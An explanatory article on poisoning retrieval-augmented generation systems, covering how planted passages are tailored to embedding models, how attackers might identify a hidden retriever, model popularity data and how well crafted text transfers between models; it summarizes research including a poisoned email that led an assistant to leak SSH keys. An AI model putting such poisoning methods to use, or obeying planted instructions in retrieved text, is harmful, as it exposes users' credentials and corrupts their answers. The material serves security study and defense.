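# Shared embedding models in retrieval-augmented generation and what attackers can know about a hidden retriever

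## What does an attacker need to know about a retriever?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. A chatbot can then answer from a company's manuals, a mailbox, medical journals or the open web, including material that appeared after the model's training ended. The retriever is the part of the system that ranks the stored passages. It commonly uses an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together.

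Anyone who can write to the stored documents can try corpus poisoning, which means planting text that the retriever will pass to the language model for questions the attacker cares about. The planted text may state a false answer or contain instructions that the language model then carries out. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one poisoned email led an assistant built on GPT-4o to leak a user's SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to other machines, in over 80% of trials.

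Planted text has an effect only if the retriever picks it, and that choice depends on the retriever's embedding model. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) points out that deployed systems rarely reveal which model they use. How much this protects them depends on what an attacker would do with the information, which in turn depends on how the retriever ranks text.

### How dense retrieval ranks passages

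Retrieval by embeddings is called dense retrieval. A standard reference is *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system built on English Wikipedia. The articles were split into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder network turned each passage into a vector of 768 numbers, and indexing software stored the vectors ahead of time. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too, finds the k passages with the closest vectors (the top-k), and passes them to the model that produces the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues used a k of 20 to 100, but current RAG systems often use far fewer passages. For example, the popular open-source application OpenWebUI, in the set-up that Garra and colleagues tested, passes three to its language model.

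Unlike keyword search, embedding search can find relevant passages that don't use the same words as the question. It can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage that only mentions a "villain".

Most systems measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a question q, a passage p and an embedding model E,

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(p)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\;\lVert E(p)\rVert}$$

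The value runs from −1 to 1, and the retriever sorts the passages by it. Some systems use the plain dot product, the numerator alone, which also favors long vectors. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) tested nine popular models and found those that rank by dot product more vulnerable to planted text than those that rank by cosine.

The formula assumes that one model embeds both questions and passages, and *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes a typical system this way. Karpukhin and colleagues, however, trained two networks, one for questions and one for passages. The difference hardly affects an attacker, because the two networks form a pair and identifying the retriever identifies both.

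### The same text under two models

A small example shows why the choice of model matters so much. All vectors in it have length 1, so their cosine similarity equals their dot product. This is also true of many real systems, because OpenAI normalizes its embeddings to length 1 by default. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that two models, A and B, produce the same vectors for the question and an honest passage, but different vectors for the planted passage.

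| Text | Vector under A | Score under A | Vector under B | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | (1, 0) | | (1, 0) | |
| Honest passage | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 |
| Planted passage | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 |

Under model A, the planted passage scores 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96 and ranks first. Under model B, the same passage scores 0.60 and ranks second. If the system passes on only the top-ranked passage, the planted text reaches the language model only under model A.

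Real systems have hundreds of dimensions and sometimes millions of competing passages, but an attack still succeeds when the planted passage scores higher than the k-th best honest passage. Chang and colleagues write this condition out and note that the attacker cannot compute that honest passage's score, because it depends on documents the attacker has not seen. The planted passage's own score depends only on the question, the planted text and the embedding model. The attacker writes the text and can often guess the question, so the model is the only other thing the attacker needs to know. An attacker who has the model can maximize the planted passage's score without reading any stored document. Chang and colleagues do this, as do Ben-Tov and Sharif.

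An attacker doesn't need to know the exact questions users will ask. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish attackers who know the exact questions, attackers who know only the subject (a public figure, say) and attackers who know almost nothing about what users will ask. They regard the second case as the realistic one, and an attacker in that position can work from a handful of invented questions on the subject. Their attack got planted text into the top results for most questions on a subject while adding as little as 0.0001% to the corpus.

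An attacker can sometimes succeed without this knowledge by simply writing something relevant. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can neither inspect nor query the retriever. They planted five texts per target question among 2.7 million legitimate ones and got the false answer they wanted for 97% of the questions. Chang and colleagues, however, found that malicious text with no special preparation never surfaced for natural questions in any of 11 standard test collections. The two results are compatible because Zou and colleagues wrote their texts to be close in meaning to the question, and a false answer is already about the same subject as the question. An instruction to copy someone's keys has nothing to do with a question about travel expenses, so the attacker has to add something else to make it rank highly. Knowledge of the model therefore seems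 likely to help most when the attacker's payload is off-topic or the attacker can plant only one text.

### The origin of gradient-crafted poisoning

The idea of tailoring a passage to a particular embedding model goes back to *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Earlier researchers had edited existing passages to move them up or down for one question or a few. Zhong and colleagues tried something harder, which was to create a small set of new passages that the retriever would return for a broad range of questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. They turned the example above into an optimization problem: find the text whose vector has the highest average similarity to a sample of questions. They solved it by swapping one word fragment at a time, using the model's gradients (the calculated effect of small input changes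 on the score) to choose the swaps.

An attack counted as successful for a question if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20. Against Contriever, an open retriever trained without labeled examples, a single passage succeeded for 84% of test questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and 50 passages succeeded for 99%. Fifty passages prepared on those searches also succeeded for 94% of questions in a collection of financial documents. Other models were more resistant. Against a version of Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, 50 passages succeeded for only 19% of questions. Reaching at least 50% on every tested retriever took 500 passages, which is still under 0.02% of the Natural Questions corpus.

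The most quoted figures in this line of work come from attacks on Contriever, which Ben-Tov and Sharif later found abnormally easy to attack, so they may overstate how vulnerable other retrievers are. Zhong and colleagues' results also suggest that an attacker needs to know which model a hidden retriever uses, because passages built for one model succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against a similar model and never against a model from another family.

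### What "knowing the retriever" can mean

Papers on these attacks often say whether the attacker knows the retriever. "Knowing the retriever" covers at least four separate things, and an attacker can have some without the others.

The most limited knowledge an attacker can have is the embedding model's name. The name isn't useful by itself, but what else the attacker can get depends on which model it is. If it is an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, the attacker can download it within minutes. If it is an API-only model, a commercial service that returns vectors but keeps its parameters private, the attacker can pay to query it.

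A customer of an embedding service can embed any text they choose. An attacker can therefore submit a draft passage, compare its vector with that of the expected question, and revise the draft. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020), a study of what vectors reveal about the texts behind them, already treated this as a separate form of access, in which anyone can compute the vector of a chosen text but nobody can see inside the model. Using only this access, Chang and colleagues got a planted text retrieved nearly every time across eight embedding models, for as little as $0.21 per target question on OpenAI's models. Their attacker sees neither the corpus nor any parameters, but does know the name of the model to send the drafts to.

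An attacker who also has the model's weights can use gradients to calculate which changes to a text will raise its score, while a customer has to find out by trial. The methods of Zhong and colleagues and of Ben-Tov and Sharif both require this access. The distinction between customers and attackers with the weights is less clear than it seems, however. According to Raelijohn and colleagues, Tamber and colleagues (2025) trained local copies of commercial embedding models using only the vectors those models returned, and the copies kept most of the originals' retrieval performance.

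Query access to the deployed system means that the attacker can send questions to the application and see what it returns, which is rarely a vector. Garra and colleagues describe three cases. A search service may show the full ranking, a RAG application may list the passages it used in no particular order, and a chatbot may show only its finished answer. An attacker can have this access without knowing which model is running, or can know the model from a product's documentation but have no account on the company's internal assistant.

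Security researchers sort such distinctions into three labels: white-box for an attacker with full inside knowledge of the target, gray-box for partial knowledge, and black-box for little or none. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses this scale. The labels fit the four kinds of knowledge badly, because Zou and colleagues' attacker, who cannot query the retriever at all, and Chang and colleagues' attacker, who can embed anything with it, are both called black-box.

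The embedding model is the largest unknown, but even all four together would leave other parts of the retriever unknown. Garra and colleagues found that OpenWebUI by default splits documents into chunks of 1,000 characters with an overlap of 100, and has a language model rewrite the user's question before the search. Operators can also switch on a reranker, a second model that reorders the fetched passages before the best few are passed on. A planted passage that scores highest on embedding similarity can still fail if chunking splits it or the reranker moves it down.

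### Three routes to the model's name

Since the name opens the way to either the weights or the commercial interface, the practical question is how an outsider would get it.

If many applications use the same few models, an attacker can guess that a retriever uses the most common one and expect to be right some of the time. Ben-Tov and Sharif defend their assumption of full access to the weights partly by pointing to the popularity of the small open model MiniLM-L6. As of February 2025, it had more than 300 million downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and appeared in more than 70,000 code projects on GitHub. These figures are signs of wide use, but not every download leads to a deployment, and neither figure gives the probability that a particular system runs MiniLM-L6.

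Public disclosure is a more direct way to learn which retriever an application uses. Zou and colleagues cite NVIDIA's RAG application ChatRTX, whose default retriever is the openly available model UAE-Large-V1. Ben-Tov and Sharif name OpenWebUI and the search engine Meilisearch as products that use open models. Disclosure can also be partial. Raelijohn and colleagues observe that OpenAI and Cohere document the embedding models they offer, and conclude that an attacker can treat the list of candidates as public. That is reasonable, but a vendor's catalog only lists the models customers could have chosen. It doesn't show which model a given application uses, or whether its developers chose that vendor at all. Similarly, a published default may not be the model in use, because operators can change it.

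The remaining route is to infer the model from the system's behavior, which is known as fingerprinting. Different models return different passages for the same question, so the results can help identify the model. Raelijohn and colleagues assume that the system searches a public collection of documents. They send it questions, work out which documents each candidate model would have returned, and rule out the candidates whose results do not match what they observe. Garra and colleagues use the chatbot's answers instead of the returned documents. They tested 53 retrievers, 19 of which were on the attacker's list of candidates. Using 190 questions per system, they either named the right model or correctly concluded that it was not on the list in 92.5% of cases.

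Only this last route requires query access, which many attackers lack. For example, someone who emails a company whose assistant searches the staff's mail can place text where the system will read it, but cannot ask the assistant anything or see its answers. Such a person is a blind attacker. Zou and colleagues' black-box setting describes nearly the same position, and it also applies to someone who edits a Wikipedia page in the hope that some unknown system will index it.

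A blind attacker can only guess which model a retriever uses, based on how popular each model is and what has been disclosed. This information is about models and products in general, so it can't confirm what a particular operator has installed. The attacker also gets no feedback after planting the text and so can't tell whether the guess was right. Someone able to plant several passages could prepare one for each likely model. Chang and colleagues limit their attacker to a single planted item, so a blind attacker would have to choose one model or write one text meant to work against several.

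## How many applications share the same few embedding models?

A blind attacker's guess is useful only if a few embedding models account for a large share of all RAG systems. Public data on this includes download counts, mentions in public code, traffic through commercial services and the default settings of popular tools. Each source covers a different part of the market, and the most common model differs between sources.

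### Downloads of open models

Ben-Tov and Sharif's figure of 300 million downloads for MiniLM-L6, from February 2025, is probably a total over more than a month. They don't state a period, but Hugging Face usually shows downloads for the last month only, and the page for one of Qwen's embedding models labels its count that way. In early April 2025, Hugging Face listed 89.8 million downloads for MiniLM-L6, under its full name all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Comparing the 300 million with the 260 million shown in late May 2026 would therefore suggest a decline, although monthly downloads had nearly tripled since April 2025.

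The table below compares some widely downloaded open models. The April figures are Hugging Face's monthly counts, which Mixpeek, a search software vendor, republishes on its page *all-MiniLM-L6-v2-onnx*. The June figure comes from Mixpeek's *bge-m3* page, and the rest come directly from Hugging Face.

| Model | Monthly downloads, April 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 213.1 million | 260 million (May) |
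| paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 37.8 million | 48 million (May) |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 34.8 million | – |
| bge-m3 | 18.2 million | 36.1 million (June) |
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 13.5 million | – |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | – | 7.0 million (August) |

MiniLM's April count is more than five times that of the next model, and the top three all come from one project, Sentence Transformers. The exact numbers are not very reliable, but they don't vary enough to explain MiniLM's lead. The count for bge-m3 doubled in two months, and Hugging Face's *Models that are currently deployed by the hf-inference provider* listed all-mpnet-base-v2 at 27.6 million in mid-April, a fifth below Mixpeek's figure for the same month.

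Quality doesn't explain the lead either. Qwen reports that its largest embedding model ranked first on a well-known multilingual leaderboard in June 2025, and the rival scores it lists don't include MiniLM. But MiniLM has only 22.7 million parameters, compared with 600 million for the smallest Qwen3 embedding model, so it runs quickly on ordinary computers. It is also the default in some popular software.

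Repeated fetching can inflate these counts. A test server, for example, may start empty and download the model again on every run. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to sentence-transformers* warns that download counts for Python packages may include automated builds and mirror sites, and the same presumably goes for models. In May 2026, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 25.8 million monthly downloads of sentence-transformers, the library usually used to run MiniLM. The model itself had about ten times as many. Other software can load the model too, and some servers come with the library already installed, so the ratio doesn't measure the inflation exactly. Still, the number of applications must be far below the 260 million monthly downloads.

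Download counts also miss real use. A company that downloads a model once and serves it for three years adds one download. Some products have their users download models from somewhere other than the original page. For example, xberg's *Embedding Models* offers unmodified copies of MiniLM and several other models, which xberg's users download from xberg. Models available only through an API have no download counts.

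Counting mentions in public code avoids the problem of repeated fetching but introduces others. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted 70,000 GitHub projects for MiniLM-L6 alone, far more than the 5,182 repositories that Ecosyste.ms lists as depending on the whole sentence-transformers library. The gap is probably because a name search finds tutorials, copied projects and abandoned experiments, whereas a dependency index counts only projects that formally declare the library and that the index covers. Neither number includes the private code of the companies an attacker would most like to reach.

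### Traffic to commercial models

OpenRouter lets developers use many companies' models through one account and publishes usage rankings. According to a mirrored copy of these rankings, OpenAI received 48.3% of embedding requests in the week beginning October 26, 2026. A company whose name is missing from the copy, apparently Google, was second with 19.1%, and Qwen was third with 18.6%. The most requested model was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, with 152 million requests, more than twice as many as Qwen3 Embedding 8B in second place.

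MiniLM dominates the download counts but isn't in the top ten by gateway traffic, probably because people can run it for free on their own machines instead of paying a gateway. Downloads and gateway traffic thus reflect two groups of users with different habits, and an attacker who looked at only one group would make the wrong first guess about the other.

The order also depends on what OpenRouter counts. OpenRouter's *Text Embedding Models* ranks models by the amount of text processed, and in late November 2026 Qwen3 Embedding 8B was first and text-embedding-3-small second. The order may have changed in the intervening weeks, but ranking by text and ranking by requests can also give different results on the same day, because one request may contain a short question or a whole batch of documents. Neither measure shows how many applications use a model, which is what an attacker wants to know.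 A single customer who embeds a large archive can outweigh thousands of small chatbots. In OpenRouter's *Batch Rankings*, a table of jobs that customers submit in bulk, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 rose by more than 999% in one week, and a few large indexing jobs could cause such a jump. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google don't appear in any of these rankings.

### Default models in popular tools

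Many developers never choose an embedding model, because their tools choose one for them. According to the documentation of Llama Stack, an open-source framework for AI applications, the server uses the model named in the request if there is one. Otherwise it uses the model in the operator's configuration, or the system default if the operator hasn't set one.

Several vendors publish their default embedding models. Open WebUI's *Environment Variable Configuration* lists MiniLM as the default for the chat application that Garra and colleagues tested. Google Cloud's *Use embedding models with RAG Engine* gives the default for Google's hosted RAG service. Red Hat discusses its default in a public planning ticket, which lists all-mpnet-base-v2 as the first candidate in a proposal to replace the bge family of models.

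| Tool | Default embedding model | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Other Sentence Transformers models, or models run through Ollama or OpenAI |
| Google's RAG Engine | text-embedding-005 | Two other Google models, five open E5 models, fine-tuned models |
| Llama Stack | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 or IBM's granite-embedding-125m-english, depending on the version | Any model the operator configures |
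| Red Hat's RAG pipeline | A bge model, under review | Four Sentence Transformers candidates to replace it |
| NVIDIA's ChatRTX | UAE-Large-V1, according to Zou and colleagues | – |

These five tools are examples, not a representative sample. MiniLM appears twice, but the industry has no common default. The table mainly helps an attacker guess the model once they know the tool.

How good that guess is depends on how many operators keep the default, and the documentation gives no figure for this. It does show that alternatives can take more work. In Google's service, customers can use Google's own models at once but have to deploy an E5 model themselves before using it. Some developers will still leave the default unintentionally by copying Google's sample code, which names the older text-embedding-004. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* uses text-embedding-3-small in its example, and that model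 also has the most requests on OpenRouter. The example may have contributed to its popularity, but there could be other reasons.

ICER's *LabNotebook LLM Embeddings* (2025), a guide from the research computing center at Michigan State University, lists all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the preloaded default and explains how to replace it with another model from Hugging Face. With some exceptions, the center supports only models with at most 384 dimensions, which is the length of MiniLM's vectors. By comparison, all-mpnet-base-v2 has 768. Users who want a better model therefore have fewer options than the Hugging Face catalog suggests. The guide is on the web, so outsiders can learn both the default and the limit.

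The figures on downloads, code, traffic and defaults support the claim that a handful of models are very widely used. But none of them comes from a census of deployments, so we can't use them to make a statement such as "MiniLM runs in 30% of RAG systems". A census would have to sample running applications and identify the model behind each one, which operators rarely reveal.

### Why operators keep the model they started with

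An operator who changes the embedding model has to embed the whole corpus again. Each model has its own coordinate system, so the distance between a question's vector from the new model and a passage's vector from the old one is meaningless. This is true even if both models produce vectors with 768 dimensions, as all-mpnet-base-v2 and bge-base-en-v1.5 do. If one vector has 384 dimensions and the other has 768, the similarity formula doesn't apply. RAGLite's *Embedding Models Comparison and Selection Guide*, the documentation of a small RAG tool, gives this difference in dimensions as the reason to rebuild the index.

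A rebuild would require computing 21 million new vectors for the Wikipedia collection that Karpukhin and colleagues used. Retesting the system may take more work than that. RAGLite's instructions for moving from MiniLM to MPNet also change the chunk size, and an operator who changes both the model and the chunks will want to test the system's answers again before putting it back into service.

According to Google Cloud, a corpus in Google's RAG Engine keeps the same embedding model for its lifetime. Customers who want another model have to create a new corpus and import their data again. They also have to do this if Google discontinues the standard model they use, because even existing corpora can then no longer use it.

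Existing vectors can also limit which embedding model newer software uses. Open WebUI can search an outside vector database, and for several common database types it embeds the user's question with the model the operator has configured. This has to be the same model that produced the stored vectors. The model in such a system therefore depends on what the company used when it first built the database, and Open WebUI's default is a poor guide to it.

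Traffic data is consistent with this inertia. Gemini Embedding 2 appeared in OpenRouter's catalog in May 2026, yet its predecessor still received 31.7 million requests in the autumn ranking. A system with an index built with the older model has to keep sending its questions to that model. Software updates also lag, although they are much easier than re-embedding. In November 2026, pepy.tech's *sentence-transformers* page listed 5.1.2 as the library's most downloaded release over the preceding quarter, with 18.7% of downloads, even though version 6.3.0 was already out.

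Old popularity data therefore remains useful to an attacker. A company that embedded its corpus in 2024 probably still uses a model that was popular then, so the application's age may be a better clue to its embedding model than this month's rankings.

### What concentration is worth to someone who guesses

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one embedding model is used in 30% of deployments, a second in 20%, a third in 15%, a fourth in 10%, and five others in 5% each. An attacker who knows these shares and prepares only for the most common model matches 30% of deployments. An attacker who can plant one passage for each of the top three models covers 30 + 20 + 15 = 65%. A fourth passage adds 10 percentage points, and each one after that adds 5.

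Economists measure concentration by adding up the squared shares:

$$0.30^2+0.20^2+0.15^2+0.10^2+5\times 0.05^2=0.175$$

The result, 0.175, is the probability that two deployments picked at random use the same model. Its inverse, 1/0.175 ≈ 5.7, is the effective number of models, which means this market of nine models is as concentrated as one with between five and six models of equal share. The effective number is useful for comparing markets, but the shares themselves are more useful to an attacker, who can guess the most common model instead of picking one at random. That guess is right 30% of the time here, compared with about 17.5% in a market of 5.7 equal models.

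The same calculation for the ten leading models in OpenRouter's autumn ranking gives text-embedding-3-small 41% of requests and the top three 72%, with an effective number of about 4.2 models. These values slightly overstate the concentration because they leave out every model below tenth place. They also describe requests on one gateway, so an attacker can't use them as the odds that a particular company's assistant uses a given model.

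An attacker who knows something about the target should use a model's share among similar operators rather than its share of the whole market. Suppose that 70% of Open WebUI's operators keep MiniLM (again an invented figure). An attacker who learns from a job advertisement that a company runs Open WebUI should put the probability of MiniLM at 70%. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps all its data on Google Cloud probably doesn't use the most downloaded model on Hugging Face.

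### What makes guessing harder

New embedding models keep arriving. Gemini Embedding 2 reached third place by requests on OpenRouter only about five months after it was listed there, and NVIDIA's nemotron-3-embed-1b joined the catalog in the summer of 2026. New applications can adopt such models at once because they have no old vectors to replace. Defaults change too, as they have in Llama Stack and may soon at Red Hat, so installations of the same tool can have different default models depending on when their operators set them up.

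Download counts don't show how many applications use a fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model trained further on the developer's own data. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* mentions more than 6,000 models from its community. One of them, described in Hugging Face's *SentenceTransformer based on sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, is a retrieval model fine-tuned from MiniLM. It still produces vectors of 384 numbers, but fine-tuning changed its weights and therefore the vectors. A developer who makes such a model first downloads the original, which raises MiniLM's count even though the finished application runs a different model.

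Many of these models never become public. Google's customers can fine-tune its embedding models and own the result, which keeps working after Google retires the original. This gives customers who want to avoid forced migrations a reason to move to a model that no outsider can download or rent. Raelijohn and colleagues mention the research tools of Semantic Scholar and OpenEvidence as services whose embedding models outsiders can reach only through the service itself. If such a service uses its own model, an attacker has no popularity figures to guess from.

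Suppose that in the invented market, a third of the leading model's deployments run private fine-tuned versions, each different from the others. The leader's share falls from 30% to 20%, and the other 10% of the market is split among models that each have almost no share. Three guesses now cover 55% of deployments instead of 65%, and the effective number of models rises from 5.7 to about 8. The attacker would lose less coverage if text written for the original model also worked against its fine-tuned versions.

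Two applications can run the same public model and still embed a question differently. Qwen's embedding models accept an instruction in front of each question, such as a description of the search task, and Qwen recommends that developers write their own. The smallest of these models also lets developers choose any vector length from 32 to 1,024. An attacker who correctly guesses such a model may therefore still compute a different score from the system's.

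## Does text crafted for one embedding model work against another?

An attacker who guesses the wrong embedding model can still succeed if the planted text also ranks highly under the right one. Security researchers call this transfer, and published measurements of it vary widely. Shao, Lin and colleagues (*POISONCRAFT*, 2025) crafted text on two open models and tested it on three of OpenAI's, where it reached the top 50 results for fewer than 6% of questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Joint-GCG*, 2025) moved text between two open models and report success for 80% to 100% of questions. Most of the gap probably comes from how much of the planted text repeats the question's wording, since text that repeats it scores as relevant under almost any model.

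### The objective behind crafted passages

Zhong and colleagues searched for a passage with the highest average similarity to a sample of questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif show that this amounts to aiming at a single point. If Q is the sample of questions, p the planted passage and E the embedding model, then

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\cdot E(p)=\bar{q}\cdot E(p),\qquad \bar{q}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)$$

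The left side has one term per question, while the right side uses only the average of the question vectors, called the centroid. The formula is for dot products, but it also covers cosine similarity if all vectors have length 1. The attacker computes the centroid once and looks for a text whose vector points in the same direction as the centroid.

Suppose an attacker targets two related questions whose vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their centroid is (0.8, 0.4). A passage vector of length 1 in this direction is about (0.894, 0.447) and scores 0.894 with both questions. If the two questions are unrelated, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the centroid is (0.5, 0.5) and the best passage scores only 0.707 with each. If legitimate passages score 0.80, the planted passage ranks above them in the first case and below them in the second. The more varied the questions are, the lower the score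 a single passage can reach with all of them. Attackers who can plant several passages therefore sort the questions into clusters and write one passage for each cluster.

Computing the centroid is easy, but finding a text whose vector lies near it is hard because words, unlike vectors, can't be adjusted in small steps. Like Zhong and colleagues' attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE uses gradients to choose which word fragments to swap, but it swaps several in each round. The attacker then adds the finished string to the end of the message they want to spread.

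This procedure keeps any replacement that raises the score under the chosen model. Some replacements are words related to the subject, which would raise the score under most models. Others raise it only because of a quirk of the chosen model. How well the text works against another model depends on the proportion of each kind.

### Low transfer between unrelated models

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested the passages they had crafted for each of nine models on the other models, counting how often one reached the top 10. Transfer was limited overall and occurred mainly within families of models that share a base: between Contriever and its fine-tuned version Contriever-MS, between two models built on MPNet, and between E5 and Arctic. A family can include models from different companies, since Snowflake trained Arctic on top of Microsoft's E5. Zhong and colleagues, using a weaker optimizer, had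 found almost no transfer even between similar models.

Given the family results, text crafted for a public model may also work against versions that companies fine-tune privately. Contriever-MS is Contriever trained further on search data, much as a company might train MiniLM further on its own documents. But a company with unusual data or a long training run could produce a model that differs more from its original than Contriever-MS does.

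Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that text aimed at all kinds of questions transferred less well than text aimed at a single subject. They did not try to make their passages transferable, so an attacker who did, for example by optimizing against several models at once, might get better results.

Most embedding models are built on BERT, an older Google language model, and split text into word fragments the way it does. Differences in splitting therefore can't be the main reason transfer fails. The cause must lie largely in how the networks process the fragments.

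Shao and colleagues studied an attacker who knows neither the users' questions nor their subjects and wants a chatbot to recommend a particular website. Each planted document contained an instruction to recommend the site, ten words common in questions generally, and an optimized suffix. They optimized the suffixes for either Contriever or SimCSE, another open model, using 690 sample questions from a collection of Google searches, sorted into 14 subjects. They then planted about 13,400 documents, making up 0.5% of a corpus of 2.7 million passages. The table shows how often at least one planted document reached the top 50 for other questions from the same collection.

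| Model tested | Text built on Contriever | Text built on SimCSE |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 69.0% | 20.6% |
| SimCSE | 5.1% | 41.8% |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 5.4% | 5.6% |

Text built on Contriever worked for 69% of questions on Contriever itself but for only 3.2% on text-embedding-3-small, the most requested model in OpenRouter's autumn ranking. Zhong and colleagues' method did worse, at 0.8% to 2.3% across OpenAI's three models. Shao and colleagues conclude that their attack remains effective when transferred, including to models whose weights are secret. That conclusion seems generous, since the attack plants 13,400 documents to reach about one question in twenty. A cutoff of 50 is also much looser than Open WebUI's three passages, and fewer of the planted documents would have ranked in the top three.

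The few successes seem to come from the optimized suffix. When Shao and colleagues left it out, the planted documents never reached the top 20 on Contriever and did so for at most 0.07% of questions on SimCSE. But the suffixes also contain ordinary topic words. In one example, a document retrieved for a question about a television series includes words about filming and episodes. Such words may be part of why the suffix carried over to other models.

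### Text that starts from the question

Wang and colleagues targeted one question with each planted document and copied that question into it. They then added a string of 32 word fragments, optimized for both the retriever and the language model that writes the answer. They tested 100 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing searches, and counted an attempt as successful if the planted document ranked in the retriever's top five results. Their two retrievers were a version of Contriever and a model from the bge family, which Red Hat has used as a default.

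Their results look like strong transfer, but they need to be compared with how the same documents perform when they aren't optimized for a retriever. The ranges in the table cover the two language models Wang and colleagues used.

| Planted document | Success on Contriever | Success on bge |
|---|---|---|
| Not optimized | 98% | 70% |
| Optimized for the language model only | 96% | 73–74% |
| Optimized for the other retriever | 96–100% | 80–87% |
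| Optimized for this retriever | 100% | 99% |

On Contriever, the unoptimized documents already succeeded for 98% of questions, so the 96% to 100% success of transferred documents is not evidence of transfer. The results on bge are more informative. Optimizing for bge raised success by 29 points, from 70% to 99%, while optimizing for Contriever raised it by 10 to 17 points. The gain from optimizing for Contriever was only 7 to 13 points when compared with documents optimized only for the language model. Some of the optimization carries over, but most of the documents' success on the other model comes from the copied question.

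Copying the target question into a passage helps under any embedding model because text that repeats a question is bound to be similar to it. An attacker needs no model to do this. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested it with hostile statements that were unrelated to the target question and never reached the top 10 on their own. When they filled the rest of each passage with the question, the passages reached the top 10 for 31% to 96% of questions, depending on the model. On MiniLM the rate was 33%, and GASLITE raised it to 100%.

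This trick requires knowing the question. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried to target a whole subject with a single passage made up of sample questions about it. On eight of the nine models, the passage never reached the top 10 for new questions about that subject. On Contriever, it did so for 16% of them.

For each target question, *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) starts from even more relevant text, the passage that the retriever already ranks first. The attack rewrites some of the passage's words, several at a time, while keeping it fluent. A language model then adds a sentence that supports a false answer. On Contriever, the model used for the optimization, the finished documents reached the top 10 for 84.6% of questions in a corpus of 361,000 passages. On retrievers that the attack had not used, including commercial embedding models, the average was 64.7%.

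This is the best evidence that text can transfer to unrelated models and still read naturally, but the transfer probably comes more from the starting passage than from the optimization. A passage that ranks first under one good retriever usually answers the question, so other good retrievers will tend to rank it highly too. Qian explains that the optimization is meant to keep the passage's rank from falling sharply once the false claim is added, not to make it rank better than the original.

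The attacker also needs to know the question and find a passage that ranks first for it, which is feasible for Wikipedia but not for a company's private files. Larger corpora contain more competing passages, and in a test that simulated 21 million passages, the attack's success rate fell from 84.6% to 74.2%.

A document that transfers to a new embedding model may still fail in the complete system, because rerankers and hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, give the system other ways to judge relevance. Qian tested both, along with having the language model read each passage separately. Without these defenses, the language model endorsed the false answer for 57.5% of questions. Combining defenses at the retrieval and answering stages reduced this to 25.6%, and the strongest combination reduced it to 21.3%. An attack adapted to a particular reranker recovered about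 6 points of its top-10 success rate.

### How topic words affect transfer

Garra and colleagues tested the role of topic words directly. They optimized questions instead of passages, looking for a question whose vector lies close to that of a chosen passage, which is the same problem with the roles swapped. They wanted questions that work on only one model so they could use them to identify that model.

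When the optimizer could use words on the passage's topic, the chosen passage reached the top three on other models in 56.2% of cases. With those words blocked, the rate fell to 3.0%. On the intended model, blocking them lowered the rate only from 99.4% to 91.4%.

The optimizer can therefore get nearly the same result on its own model with or without topic words. When topic words are available, it uses them, and the text often works on other models too. Otherwise, it finds a combination of words that its own model places close to the passage but other models don't. The experiment tested questions, so the exact percentages may not apply to planted passages, but the 53-point difference is large enough that its direction is hard to doubt.

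Topic words can also explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Wang and colleagues' documents contain the exact question, and Qian's begin as good answers to it. In both cases, the wording is mainly what gets the documents retrieved, and it also works on other models. An attacker who targets a whole subject can include its vocabulary, but no one passage can match every way of asking about it, so the attack relies more on the optimized string. Shao and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the subject and depends almost entirely on the optimization.

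Results from Shao and colleagues support this explanation. They adapted Zou and colleagues' method by copying sample questions into the planted documents, without optimizing the documents for any retriever. On HotpotQA, whose questions resemble each other, these documents reached the top five for 82.7% of new questions on Contriever and 47.0% on SimCSE. On Google searches, which are more varied, the figures were 5.5% and 1.5%. The method therefore worked far less often on both models when the sample questions did not resemble the real ones.

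An attacker who can predict what users will ask has much less need to know which embedding model the system uses. A human resources assistant, for example, probably gets many near-identical questions about parental leave, and a document that repeats the most likely ones has a fair chance of being retrieved whichever model is used. Questions to a general search tool are much harder to predict.

### Similar embeddings but different results

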